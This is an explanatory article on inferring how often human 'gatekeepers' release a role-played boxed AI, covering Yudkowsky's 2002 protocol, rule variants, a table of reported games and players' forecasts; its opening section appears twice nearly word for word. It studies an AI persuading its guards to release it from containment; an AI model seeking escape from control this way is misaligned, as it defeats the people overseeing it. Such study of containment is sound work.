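# Inferring gatekeeper failure rates from AI-box role-play outcomes

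## What is an AI-box game, and what is the gatekeeper's failure rate?

An AI-box game is a text conversation between two people. One plays an artificial intelligence locked inside a computer, with a chat window as its only link to the world. The other plays the gatekeeper, who alone can let the AI out. The AI player tries to persuade the gatekeeper to do so, usually over about two hours. If the gatekeeper voluntarily agrees, the game ends in a release and the AI player wins. Otherwise, it ends in a hold and the gatekeeper wins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, played the AI in the first two games in March and July 2002. Other people have since reported their own games, but most of the reports contain little beyond the result.

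The game was not designed to measure how often a human guard would give way to a persuasive AI, though some readers treat its results that way.

### The dispute

The AI-box game grew out of an argument about confinement, also called boxing or containment. One side held that developers could run an AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. The other side answered that a mind much smarter than a human one (then called "transhuman") would use that channel to persuade the programmers to open the box. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message of 6 July to the SL4 mailing list, presents this argument as a dialogue. Person1, who proposes the sealed hardware, says there is "no chance" of being persuaded, since one can always just say no, and cannot imagine anything even a transhuman could say to change that. Person2, who thinks humans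 are not secure, offers to test this in a private chat of at least two hours. Person2 will play the AI and pay Person1 $10 if the AI is still in the box afterwards.

The game is meant to challenge Person1's absolute claim. When Michael Wiik, a list member, objected that he could not see what such experiments would prove, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that people kept saying they could not imagine being convinced, and that the point was "to show that they are wrong". One genuine release counts against a claim of "no chance", however many other gatekeepers keep the AI in the box. Estimating a failure rate requires counting those holds as carefully as the releases, which the original dispute did not require.

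Yudkowsky also distinguished the game from role-playing for fun. Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, considered running it with his gaming group. Yudkowsky asked on 8 July that anyone reporting such a session label it as role-playing, because role-players want both sides to have a fair chance. In the experiment, he wrote, an AI side with no chance of winning "would have been a fair answer to the question". He thought that answer mattered a great deal. He considered larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory around the machine, moot if one could clearly demonstrate that the humans cannot keep the AI in.

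### The 2002 protocol

The best-known AI-box rules are not quite the ones that produced the first results, because Yudkowsky wrote them down only after the second game. For the first two games, the players agreed on two conditions, secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky says on the protocol page that he voluntarily followed the AI player's rules in both games, and that he wishes he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's rules beforehand.

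The AI player may promise anything within the story, but real-world promises, side payments and threats are not allowed. The only money that changes hands is the "handicap" that the AI player pays the gatekeeper if the AI stays in, which was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper really and voluntarily decides to let the AI go. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count. Concessions that a real AI could obviously exploit do not count either, such as accepting a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device or giving the AI an internet connection that can send arbitrary requests.

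The gatekeeper must talk to the AI for the agreed minimum time and may not stall by demanding things that nobody could simulate. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player may reply "here's a cure for cancer", and the cure counts as real in the game. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player may say that the week has passed. The AI player also supplies the result of every test the gatekeeper runs on the AI and the backstory of how the AI's makers built it. The gatekeeper decides alone, without a committee in the story or friends to consult in real life.

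The gatekeeper, however, can resist by any means, including logic, illogic, flat refusal, and even dropping out of character, as long as the conversation continues. The gatekeeper doesn't have to care about the backstory either. The AI player settles the facts of the story, but the gatekeeper can accept all of them and still refuse to let the AI out. One commenter on a LessWrong essay about the games overstated this rule, writing that if the AI player says "you won't get arrested if you let me out", the gatekeeper has to play as though that were true.

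If the players disagree about the rules, the gatekeeper has the final word. The gatekeeper also announces any release, so the AI player cannot win by cheating without the gatekeeper's consent, as Yudkowsky pointed out to Wiik. The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more. Yudkowsky defended this rule on 9 July as a way to stop readers from deciding that they would have held out. The protocol suggests that the players publicly announce the game and the handicap in advance.

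The gatekeeper must "remain engaged" but may also simply refuse to be convinced. Commenters on the same LessWrong essay argued about whether someone who answers "no" to everything counts as engaged, and one concluded that the rules contradict themselves. A comment under another player's report, *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, describes a gatekeeper strategy of answering every offer with the same polite refusal, which makes the game "basically being bored for two hours". The protocol allows a gatekeeper to do that or to weigh each argument on its merits, and there is little reason to expect both kinds of gatekeeper to release the AI equally often.

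### The failure rate as a conditional quantity

The gatekeeper's failure rate is the share of games that end in release. It looks like a single number. In fact it is a conditional probability with at least five things behind the bar:

F(g, a, r, t, s) = P(release | g, a, r, t, s)

Here g is the kind of gatekeeper, a is the AI player, r is the set of rules, t is the length of the game, and s is the outside stakes, meaning the money or reputation a player really gains or loses from the result. Changing any of the five may change F.

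Game length gives the clearest example. After the second game, in which David McFadzean was the gatekeeper, list member Hal Finney marvelled that someone with a firm commitment could change his mind in just two hours. Yudkowsky corrected him on 8 July, saying the game had run over, to around four hours in total. The gatekeeper has to listen for two hours, and the AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to stay. A later player's account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, summarises the rule differently, as saying that a gatekeeper who lasts two full hours without saying the releasing phrase wins automatically. Under this rule McFadzean's game would have counted as a hold rather than a release, assuming that he had not given way within the two hours and that the conversation had otherwise run the same.

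Let T be the time at which a given gatekeeper would give way, with T infinite if that never happens. If the gatekeeper's behaviour is fixed, the failure rate at length t is P(T ≤ t), which never falls as t grows. Real behaviour may change with the length, since a gatekeeper who knows the game ends at two hours may find it easier to hold out. The 2002 protocol sets a minimum length but no maximum, and the gatekeeper decides whether the game goes on, so a persuasive AI player also has some control over t.

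The rules also differ between sets of games. Tuxedage, who has played both the AI and the gatekeeper, found the original ruleset lacking and wrote his own alterations, as he reports in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Yudkowsky himself suggested variants. In one, the AI player must convince a whole committee of gatekeepers, or a majority of it. In another, the AI player can also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a Trojan Horse gift, and a third party reads the chat to judge whether that has happened. This extra way to win should make the gatekeeper's failure rate at least as high as in the standard game, other things being equal. Requiring the AI player to convince a whole committee probably lowers the failure rate.

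This also means that a rate measured under the 2002 rules could be higher or lower than a real guard's failure rate. The game ignores escapes by trickery, which a real AI could use, so in that respect it understates the danger. But it also denies the gatekeeper ordinary defences. According to another comment under *i played as ai in ai box*, a sensible person facing an actual AI would often say "Let me think about it overnight" and ask some other smart people, which the game doesn't allow. I see no way to tell from the rules alone which of these two errors is larger.

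## What is an AI-box game, and what is the gatekeeper's failure rate?

An AI-box game is a text conversation between two people. One plays an artificial intelligence confined to a computer, with a chat window as its only link to the world. The other plays the gatekeeper, the only one who can let the AI out. The AI player tries to persuade the gatekeeper to do so, usually over about two hours. If the gatekeeper voluntarily agrees, the game ends in a release and the AI player wins. If the AI is still inside at the end, the game is a hold and the gatekeeper wins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, played the AI in the first two games, in March and July 2002. Other people have since reported their own games, mostly giving little more than the result.

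Yudkowsky did not devise the game to measure how often a human guard would give way to a persuasive AI, though some readers treat these results that way.

### The dispute

The AI-box game grew out of an argument about confinement, also called boxing or containment. One side held that developers could run an AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. The other side answered that a mind much smarter than a human one (then called "transhuman") would use that channel to persuade the programmers to open the box. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message sent to the SL4 mailing list on 6 July, presents the argument as a dialogue between Person1, who proposes the sealed hardware, and Person2, who replies that humans are not secure. When Person1 says there is "no chance" of being persuaded, since one can always just say no, Person2 offers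 a test. They would chat privately for at least two hours, with Person2 playing the AI, and Person1 would get $10 if the AI was still in the box afterwards.

Person1's claim is absolute, and Yudkowsky wanted to refute it in that form. When list member Michael Wiik said he was not sure what such experiments would prove, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that people kept saying they could not imagine being convinced, and that the point was "to show that they are wrong". A single genuine release counts against a claim of "no chance", however many holds there are. Estimating a rate requires counting the holds just as carefully, which the original dispute did not call for.

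Yudkowsky also distinguished the game from role-playing for fun. When Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, thought of trying it as a scenario with his gaming group, Yudkowsky asked him on 8 July to label any such session as role-playing, because role-players want both sides to have a fair chance. He wrote that in the experiment, an AI side with no chance of winning "would have been a fair answer to the question". He thought the answer mattered a great deal, because larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory around the machine, would be moot if one could clearly demonstrate that the humans cannot keep the AI in.

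### The 2002 protocol

The best-known rules are not quite the ones used in the first two games, because Yudkowsky wrote them down only after the second. In those games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. On the protocol page, Yudkowsky says that he voluntarily followed the AI player's rules in both games, and that he wishes he had specified the gatekeeper's rules beforehand.

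The AI player may promise anything within the story, but may not make real promises, side payments or threats. The only money involved is the "handicap", which the AI player pays the gatekeeper if the AI stays in the box. It was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper really and voluntarily decides to let the AI go, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count. Concessions that a real AI could obviously exploit don't count either, such as accepting a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device or giving the AI an internet connection that can send arbitrary requests.

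The gatekeeper must talk to the AI for the agreed minimum time and may not stall by demanding things that nobody could simulate. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply "here's a cure for cancer", and both players treat the cure as provided. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. The AI player also supplies the results of every test the gatekeeper runs on the AI and the backstory of how its makers built it. The gatekeeper must decide alone, without consulting a committee in the story or friends in real life.

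The gatekeeper can resist by any means, including logic, illogic, flat refusal and dropping out of character, as long as the conversation continues. The AI player settles the facts of the story, but the gatekeeper doesn't have to care about them, and can accept every one and still refuse to let the AI out. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* overstated the rule, writing that if the AI player says "you won't get arrested if you let me out", the gatekeeper has to play as though that were true.

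The gatekeeper settles any disagreement about the rules. The gatekeeper also announces any release, so the AI player cannot win by cheating without the gatekeeper's consent, as Yudkowsky pointed out to Wiik. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky defended this confidentiality rule on 9 July as a way to stop readers from deciding that they would have refused to release the AI. The protocol also suggests, but does not require, that the players publicly announce the game and the handicap in advance.

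The rules say that the gatekeeper must "remain engaged" but may also simply refuse to be convinced. Commenters on the *Lord of the Rings* essay argued about whether someone who answers "no" to everything counts as engaged, and one concluded that the rules contradict themselves. A comment under a player's report, *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, describes a strategy of answering every offer with the same polite refusal, which makes the game "basically being bored for two hours". There is little reason to expect a gatekeeper who does that to release the AI as often as one who weighs each argument on its merits.

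### The failure rate as a conditional quantity

The gatekeeper's failure rate is the share of games that end in release. It looks like a single number, but it is a conditional probability with at least five things behind the bar:

F(g, a, r, t, s) = P(release | g, a, r, t, s)

Here g is the kind of gatekeeper, a is the AI player, r is the set of rules, t is the length of the game, and s is the outside stakes, meaning the real money or reputation a player gains or loses by the result. The gatekeeper's failure rate is defined only when all five are specified.

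Length gives the clearest example. After the second game, in which David McFadzean was the gatekeeper, a list member named Hal Finney marvelled that someone with a seemingly firm commitment could change his mind in two hours. Yudkowsky corrected him on 8 July, saying that the game had run into overtime and lasted around four hours. The gatekeeper must listen for two hours, but the AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to stay. A later player's account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, summarises the rule differently, saying that a gatekeeper who lasts two hours without typing the releasing phrase wins automatically. Under that version, McFadzean's game would have counted as a gatekeeper win.

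Let T be the time at which a given gatekeeper would give way, infinite if that never happens. If behaviour does not depend on the game's length t, the failure rate at that length is P(T ≤ t), which cannot fall as t grows. Real behaviour may depend on t, since a gatekeeper who knows that the game ends after two hours may find it easier to hold out. The 2002 protocol sets a minimum length but no maximum, and the gatekeeper decides whether to continue past the minimum, so a persuasive AI player also has some control over t.

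The rules also vary between sets of games. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports that after playing he found the original ruleset lacking and wrote his own changes. Yudkowsky listed variants for others to try. In one, the AI player must convince a whole committee of gatekeepers, or a majority of it. In another, the AI can also win by tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a Trojan Horse gift, with a third party reading the chat to judge whether this has happened. Because the Trojan Horse variant gives the AI player an extra way to win, the gatekeeper's failure rate should be at least as high as in the standard game, other things being equal. Requiring a committee to be unanimous probably lowers the rate.

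A failure rate measured under the 2002 rules could be higher or lower than a real guard's. The rules exclude escapes by trickery, which a real AI could use, so the rate understates the danger in that respect. The rules also deny the gatekeeper some ordinary defences, which pushes the rate up. According to another comment under *i played as ai in ai box*, a person facing an actual AI would often want to think overnight and ask some other smart people, which the game forbids. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

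A good talker playing the AI will presumably win more often than a poor one, and even the best human talker may be a weak substitute for a machine. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which people held text conversations with either a human persuader or an AI, without being told which. The AI was more persuasive. Nobody in those conversations was guarding a box, so the result does not transfer directly, but it is evidence against treating a human player's record as an AI system's.

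The real money at stake in these games has varied by a factor of hundreds. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky recalls that after the $10 and $20 games, people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let the AI out, and that he played three more games on those terms.

### Three kinds of gatekeeper

Even when the AI player, rules, length and stakes are fixed, the failure rate depends on who the gatekeeper is. People who quote the games may be referring to the people who actually played, people in general, or trained staff guarding a real system.

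Some invented numbers show how far apart the three rates could be, even for the same game against the same AI player. Suppose some gatekeepers are persuadable and give way in 80% of games, while the rest give way in 5%. If 60% of the people who volunteer to play are persuadable, the rate among players is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50. If only 10% of the general population is persuadable, the rate there is 12.5%. If screening reduces the share to 1% among staff, their rate is a little under 6%. A perfect record of every game ever played would give only the 50% rate among players.

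Trained staff are the case that matters most for safety and the one least like the games. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, point out that very few people would need to interact directly with an advanced AI, so its developers could screen and train them carefully. They add that those few could face "extremely clever trickery". Screening changes *g* in the guard's favour, while replacing the human who plays the AI with a machine changes *a* against the guard. A guard's job also lasts longer than a two-hour game. Adjusting the players' failure rate for temperament alone would therefore not give the rate for trained staff.

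### "About half the time"

The *Lord of the Rings* essay gives a clear example of inferring a failure rate from game results. It compares Tolkien's Ring to a hostile AI and asks what sort of person should guard one. It describes the games as played between AI safety researchers over a few hours, and says that the AI seems to win "about half the time". The footnote cites Yudkowsky's protocol page, which lists two games, and the RationalWiki article *AI-box experiment*. Yudkowsky reports in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that his own five games ended in three releases and two holds, which one could loosely call half.

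The essay then treats the figure as a measure of Yudkowsky's personal skill, saying he can talk himself out of a box 50% of the time. It finds this hard to reconcile with how seldom prison guards let people go, and concludes that AI safety researchers are the wrong people to be gatekeepers. That may well be right. If so, the failure rate depends heavily on the kind of gatekeeper, "half" cannot serve as a general figure, and the essay's doubts about its own number are justified.

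Academic writers have also cited the games, but to support weaker claims. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) describe Yudkowsky's releases as the result of an experiment that others replicated, and infer that developers should not allow an untrusted AI two-way conversations past some level of intelligence. They give no failure rate, and their advice assumes only that persuasion can work. A year later, Babcock and colleagues called the games "informal studies", which is closer to Yudkowsky's own description. He writes on the protocol page that although he sometimes speaks of an experiment, the results are "strictly anecdotal evidence", and he leaves it to the reader's philosophy of science whether that is better than no evidence. The page listed two games at the time, both ending in the AI's release, so a simple count would have given a failure rate of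 100%.

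## Which games have been reported, and how did they end?

Most public information about individual games comes from the players. Yudkowsky announced his first two results on the SL4 list. Garret (2008), in *Reflections on being an AI in a box*, described losing a game as the AI, and pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, described winning one in the same role. During 2013 Tuxedage wrote up five games in three LessWrong posts and announced two more in short updates. lessdazed reported a single game on the same forum, and *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, also posted there, gives the AI player's account of a single game. The largest series, 26 games by Justin Corwin, is the most poorly documented. The LessWrong reference page *AI Boxing Containment* gives the number of games but not how many ended with the AI's release.

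In the table, "2002 rules" means the protocol Yudkowsky wrote after his second game, and a dash marks an unknown detail. The last column also shows whether the account comes from a player or is second-hand.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Rules | Length | Outside stakes | Result | Log public? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | Secrecy and 2-hour minimum | At least 2 h | $10 to gatekeeper on a hold | Release | No | Yudkowsky, AI player |
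| Jul 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | Secrecy and 2-hour minimum | About 4 h | $20 to gatekeeper on a hold | Release | No | Yudkowsky, AI player |
| After Jul 2002 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | — | At least 2 h | Gatekeeper's own money, up to $5,000 | Release | No | *AI-box experiment*, second-hand |
| After Jul 2002 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | — | At least 2 h | As above | Hold | No | *AI-box experiment*, second-hand |
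| After Jul 2002 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | — | At least 2 h | As above | Hold | No | *AI-box experiment*, second-hand |
| Apparently by Jul 2002 | Justin Corwin | 26 games | No time limit | — | — | Number of releases unverified | — | *AI Boxing Containment*, second-hand |
| 11 Oct 2008 | Ron Garret | Unnamed | 2002 rules | 2 h | — | Hold | No | Garret, AI player |
| Jan 2013 or shortly before | Tuxedage | MixedNuts (LeoTal) | 2002 rules | 5 h | — | Hold | No | Tuxedage, AI player |
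| By Sep 2013 | Unnamed | Unnamed | 2002 rules | — | — | Release | — | Comment under Tuxedage |
| Aug–Sep 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | 2002 rules | 1 h 20 min | — | Hold (AI player conceded) | — | Tuxedage, gatekeeper |
| Aug–Sep 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Tuxedage rules | — | $20 fee, $40 more on release | Release | No | Tuxedage, AI player |
| Sep 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | Tuxedage rules, but gatekeeper sets the facts | 2 h 30 min | $300 fee, $750 more on release | Hold | No | Tuxedage, AI player |
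| Sep 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Tuxedage rules | 5 h | $300 fee, $750 more on release | Hold | No | Tuxedage, AI player |
| Oct 2013 | Tuxedage | DEA7TH | — | — | — | Release | No | Tuxedage, AI player |
| By 30 Dec 2013 | Tuxedage | Another anonymous player | — | — | — | Release | No | Tuxedage, AI player |
| 2013 or later | Unnamed | MixedNuts | — | — | — | Hold | No | Comment under Tuxedage |
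| By mid-2014 | Khoth | Unnamed | — | — | — | Hold | Yes | Comments under pinkgothic |
| About May 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | Tuxedage rules | 2 h 30 min | None | Release | Yes, with a gap | pinkgothic, AI player |
| Probably 2023 or later | Ra | Unnamed housemate | Two-hour limit | — | — | Release | No | *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, gatekeeper |
| — | lessdazed | Normal_Anomaly | 2002 rules | — | 50 karma points, later halved | Hold | — | lessdazed, AI player |
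| — | Unnamed | DaemonicSigil | — | — | — | Hold | — | *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, AI player |
| By Sep 2013 | Various | Various | — | — | — | Four or five holds, perhaps more | Yes | Tuxedage, from memory |

### Yudkowsky's five games

The two games of 2002 were publicly documented at the time. Yudkowsky's July 2002 notice to the SL4 list links to four earlier messages about the game with Russell and three about the game with McFadzean. The protocol he wrote afterwards has the gatekeeper announce the result if the AI is let out, and suggests that the AI player announce it if the AI is kept in. Either way, the announcement comes from the loser, who has less obvious reason to invent it.

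The three later games are less well documented. Yudkowsky never added them to the protocol page, so readers who rely on it alone will miss both of his losses. Shulman played first and released the AI, and then Wallace and D. Alex each kept it in. The names and the order come from Shulman's later recollection, which agrees with Yudkowsky's count of one win in three.

The payments also changed direction. In 2002 the gatekeepers risked none of their own money, but according to *AI-box experiment*, the later opponents bet up to $5,000 of theirs against Yudkowsky. Under both arrangements, gatekeepers were worse off if they released the AI than if they kept it in the box, but Russell gave up only $10 by releasing it. The $5,000 figure matches an offer that Yudkowsky quotes as an example, and it is unclear how much each of the three later gatekeepers staked.

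*AI Boxing Containment* gives a two-hour minimum for all five games, but only McFadzean's has a known duration. Yudkowsky presumably used the written protocol for the three later games, since it existed by then, though he may have agreed on changes with people who were risking that much money.

### Corwin's 26 games

Corwin's 26 games outnumber the 20 others that have their own rows in the table, so his number of releases, which is unverified, would dominate any pooled figure. According to *AI Boxing Containment*, Yudkowsky and Corwin both got out on "many—but not all—occasions". For Corwin, this rules out both zero and 26 releases.

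Corwin described the games in a post to the SL4 list, apparently in July 2002. One figure given for the series is 24 releases of the AI, but it needs checking against that post. The other evidence is a comment under Tuxedage's report of his first win as the AI. The commenter tried to recall a set of games by a single AI player, but called the memory "extremely fallible". Another commenter said the source was probably Corwin's post. In the remembered version, every gatekeeper let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who refused to discuss the matter past a certain point because she thought artificial intelligence immoral as a field.

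If that memory is accurate and covers the whole series, Corwin had 25 releases rather than 24. Both figures are very high, but the 24 is unconfirmed, and the 25 comes from someone who could not find the post again and was not sure whether its author had made it all up. Until someone checks the original, it is safest to treat the number of releases as unknown, between 1 and 25.

Even if Corwin's count were confirmed, it would be hard to compare with Yudkowsky's. Corwin approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's approached him, and Corwin set no time limit. A game without a limit continues until the gatekeeper releases the AI or a player quits, so, other things being equal, it should end in release more often than a two-hour game.

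The same commenter remembered the AI player playing different characters, including completely honest AIs and perhaps some less intelligent than a human. The unfriendly ones supposedly got out faster on average. If the commenter is right, Corwin's 26 games included several versions of the game, and a single total would combine their results.

### The Tuxedage ruleset

Tuxedage had played one game on each side under the 2002 rules before he changed them. He objected mainly that the rules, as he read them, let a gatekeeper type "k" after everything the AI player wrote, without reading it or thinking about it, and look at Facebook or chat with other people during the game. His own ruleset requires the gatekeeper to give the AI player undivided attention and reply to what the AI player writes. The AI player doesn't have to answer the gatekeeper.

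These changes help the AI player, as Tuxedage intended. In the comments, he described his ruleset as "marginally more advantageous to the AI", because it removes the gatekeeper's worst techniques. He thought he could also have beaten SoundLogic under the 2002 rules, but that his chances against other gatekeepers would have been very slightly lower. SoundLogic, who lost to him under the new rules, saw them as patches for a few holes and didn't think they had made a difference. These are two players' opinions about one game, and the new rules would presumably make a much larger difference to a gatekeeper who had planned to type "k" for two hours.

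Players have also disagreed about what should happen if the gatekeeper leaves early. Some understand the Tuxedage ruleset as giving the AI player the win. In a discussion of another game, which an AI player called asd did not win, one commenter objected that such a result would show only that unpleasant people can drive others out of a conversation. Another suggested calling it a draw, but noted that if money changes hands at the end, a gatekeeper who is free to leave has a strong incentive to do so in the first minute. Because leaving early does not release the AI, anyone counting games under this ruleset should count releases rather than AI-player wins.

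### Tuxedage's games

Tuxedage played his first game against MixedNuts, also known as LeoTal, and published the result on 21 January 2013. The game ran for five hours (SoundLogic later mentioned six) and about 14,000 words, and MixedNuts kept the AI in. Afterwards MixedNuts said he would probably have lost if the game had not been played over text chat. Tuxedage took this as a near miss, but it still counts as a full gatekeeper win.

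About seven months later, Tuxedage played two more games, one on each side. In the first, he was the gatekeeper, and Fjoelsvider, a regular in the LessWrong chat channel, played the AI under the 2002 rules. Fjoelsvider believed that an AI could easily escape and wanted to test this. Halfway through, Tuxedage began trying to persuade the AI to stay in the box, and after 80 of the possible 120 minutes Fjoelsvider conceded, which the 2002 rules allow. The game is a hold, but it shows only that Tuxedage had not given way in the first 80 minutes.

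The second game, against SoundLogic, produced Tuxedage's first release. SoundLogic had won all his earlier games as a gatekeeper, though the report doesn't give their number. He paid $20 to play and another $40 because he lost, and the money went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The game still counts as a release, although SoundLogic later told a commenter that, after some thought, he no longer stood by his decision. He would not call it purely a spur-of-the-moment lapse, because the state of mind had "lasted quite a while".

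To find out whether he had won by skill or by luck, Tuxedage then accepted the two highest bids from the many people who had asked for a game. He reported on 27 September 2013 that he had lost both games. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have paid another $750 if they had let the AI out.

The first of them, Alexei, worried beforehand that the AI player might announce a mathematical argument that "absolutely compels" a release, and that the rules would then oblige him to obey. The 2002 protocol contains no such rule. He also worried that he might feel bound to let the AI out if the AI player declared that the AI's makers had taken impossibly good safety precautions. The players considered several fixes, such as making the AI a computer that the gatekeeper had found in a desert. They eventually agreed that the gatekeeper, rather than the AI player, would decide all the facts of the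 imagined world.

This amendment weakens the AI player considerably. In an ordinary game, the AI player can say that 150,000 people die every day the AI stays in the box. Alexei could answer that nobody dies in this world, or declare that the AI's makers had ignored safety, so it was almost certainly unfriendly. He came to believe that he would have lost under the original rules. Tuxedage thought the change had lowered his own chances only slightly and refused to use it as an excuse. One game, played under the amended rule, is not enough to show who was right.

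Alexei also had to leave as soon as the agreed two and a half hours were over, when Tuxedage still had tactics he hadn't tried. Tuxedage suspected that he would have won with more time, and resolved to ensure that future gatekeepers had at least four hours free. He may be right, or he may have been consoling himself for losing. In statistical terms the observation is censored, meaning that it shows Alexei held out for two and a half hours but not whether or when he would have given way after that.

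The second gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours and 17,000 words under the unamended Tuxedage rules. He had read Tuxedage's earlier posts, knew that Tuxedage relied on a prepared script, and used deception of his own to disrupt it. He thought there was a "large chance" he would have given in if those posts had been less detailed. Tuxedage's reports of earlier games therefore probably helped him win, an advantage that someone who had never heard of Tuxedage would not have had.

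Tuxedage won two more games before the end of the year but gave almost no details of either. He beat the gatekeeper DEA7TH in October 2013 over Skype, which can carry speech as well as text, so the game may not have been text-only. The other gatekeeper wished to remain anonymous.

### Three wins and three losses

Tuxedage last reported his record on 30 December 2013, as three wins and three losses. His dated updates fit better with a count of only his games as the AI, which would mean three releases in six games. If the three wins instead include his win as the gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider, he had two releases in five games as the AI.

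Tuxedage's January post reports one loss. An update on 5 September adds two wins, which must be those against Fjoelsvider and SoundLogic, and an update on 30 December adds two losses and two more wins. The total is four wins and three losses, but the December update gives the record as three and three. The excluded win is probably the one against Fjoelsvider, since Tuxedage played that game as gatekeeper. That leaves wins against SoundLogic, DEA7TH and the second anonymous gatekeeper, and losses to MixedNuts, Alexei and the first anonymous gatekeeper.

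Tuxedage had already begun to count this way in September. After losing to Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper, he wrote about his "four" games of AI boxing, though he had played five, including one as gatekeeper. Earlier that month, however, he had counted both roles when he put "won—Twice!" in the title of a post about one win as the AI and one as gatekeeper.

The two-in-five reading is correct only if DEA7TH and the second anonymous gatekeeper are the same person and the statement that he had "won two more" is a mistake. This is possible, because Tuxedage announced the anonymous win as a "second game" without saying what the first was, and neither game has a full report that could settle the matter. The table uses three in six because that reading doesn't require a mistake.

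### The scattered games

The remaining releases come from three AI players, one of them unidentified. When Tuxedage claimed in 2013 to be the only person other than Yudkowsky who had won as the AI, a commenter on the post linked to an earlier release, played under the 2002 rules. Tuxedage had searched for such a case without finding it, and the AI player in that game had since deleted his account. The commenter hinted at being that player but never said so outright. Alexei wrote that same month that only three people had ever won as the AI, presumably meaning Yudkowsky, Tuxedage and this player. That count leaves out Corwin, whose releases may be more than half of the total, so even players who had researched the game could overlook them.

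The second is pinkgothic, whose release is the best documented in the table. The gatekeeper, who used the name Tarwedge, agreed to play the head of the project that had built the AI, who did not know whether it was friendly and whose staff trusted his judgement completely. No money was involved, and pinkgothic expected to lose. Tarwedge led the conversation with his own questions for two of the two and a half hours, and then he let the AI out. The start of the game caught pinkgothic by surprise, and only Tarwedge was recording. His log has a gap, which the two players reconstructed from memory soon afterwards. Readers can therefore check most of this release in the log, but they have to trust the players' memories for the missing part.

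The third is Ra, who lives with the gatekeeper, according to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. They played in separate rooms and communicated only by text over Discord, a chat service. The gatekeeper had not prepared but played to win. They did not announce the game publicly beforehand, though the protocol suggests doing so, but the gatekeeper told a few friends and agreed with Ra to post about it afterwards. The log is secret. The table dates the game to 2023 or later because the gatekeeper has mentioned OpenAI and Google giving their models internet access.

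One supposed release, in a game played by someone called Khoth, should not be counted. A commenter under pinkgothic's report recalled that Khoth's approach had "apparently won once" and linked to the log. A now-anonymous user, evidently the AI player in that log, replied that it had not won. This correction is several replies down in a comment thread, and without it people would probably have counted the game as an AI victory.

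Most reports of gatekeeper wins are short. Ron Garret played the AI for two hours on a Saturday in October 2008, gave his character a name and a backstory, and failed to persuade the gatekeeper. He still came away convinced that a transhuman AI would have no trouble, and that he would eventually succeed if he tried again. MixedNuts won a second game as gatekeeper, against an AI player he didn't name. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, the AI player used a new strategy invented for the game, but it did not work on DaemonicSigil, the gatekeeper.

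The game between lessdazed and Normal_Anomaly is harder to classify. They bet 50 points of karma, the score that LessWrong users give one another by voting, and asked readers to settle the bet with their votes. The AI stayed in the box, but the players then halved the wager to 25 points because, lessdazed wrote, the outcome had depended on "variables that hadn't been specified". They seem to have regarded this as about half a win for the gatekeeper. Calculating a failure rate requires counting each game as either a hold or a failure, so the table lists this one as a hold.

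Finally, some games are reported only as a rough count. When asked in 2013 whether any logs were public, Tuxedage replied that he had seen at least four or five, all gatekeeper victories. He had earlier complained that the AI player was half-hearted about winning in most of the published logs. Some of these games may be the same as others in the table. SoundLogic also had earlier wins as gatekeeper, but there isn't even a rough count of those.

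### What the players expected

Some players estimated the chance of a release before the game. MixedNuts apparently gave Tuxedage a 3% chance. SoundLogic began at 1% and went up to 10% after hearing anecdotes about Tuxedage's earlier games. Alexei said 2%, the anonymous gatekeeper who followed him said less than 1%, and Tarwedge said 0%. With SoundLogic's higher figure, these estimates add up to less than 0.16 expected releases in five games, compared with two actual releases.

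Tuxedage erred in the other direction, overestimating the AI's chances of release. He put his chances at 90% against Alexei, before they changed the rules, and at 85% against the anonymous gatekeeper. Those forecasts imply 1.75 expected releases in two games, but there were none. Five gatekeepers are too few to show how overconfident gatekeepers are in general, but these forecasts are clearly no substitute for counting results.

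The gatekeepers' opinions after the game aren't a substitute either. When asked, SoundLogic gave Tuxedage a 90% chance of now beating an average person. Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper, who had both just kept Tuxedage in the box, told him 80% and 90%. All three estimates are well above his record of about one release in two games. They couldn't be checked because he had never played against an average person.

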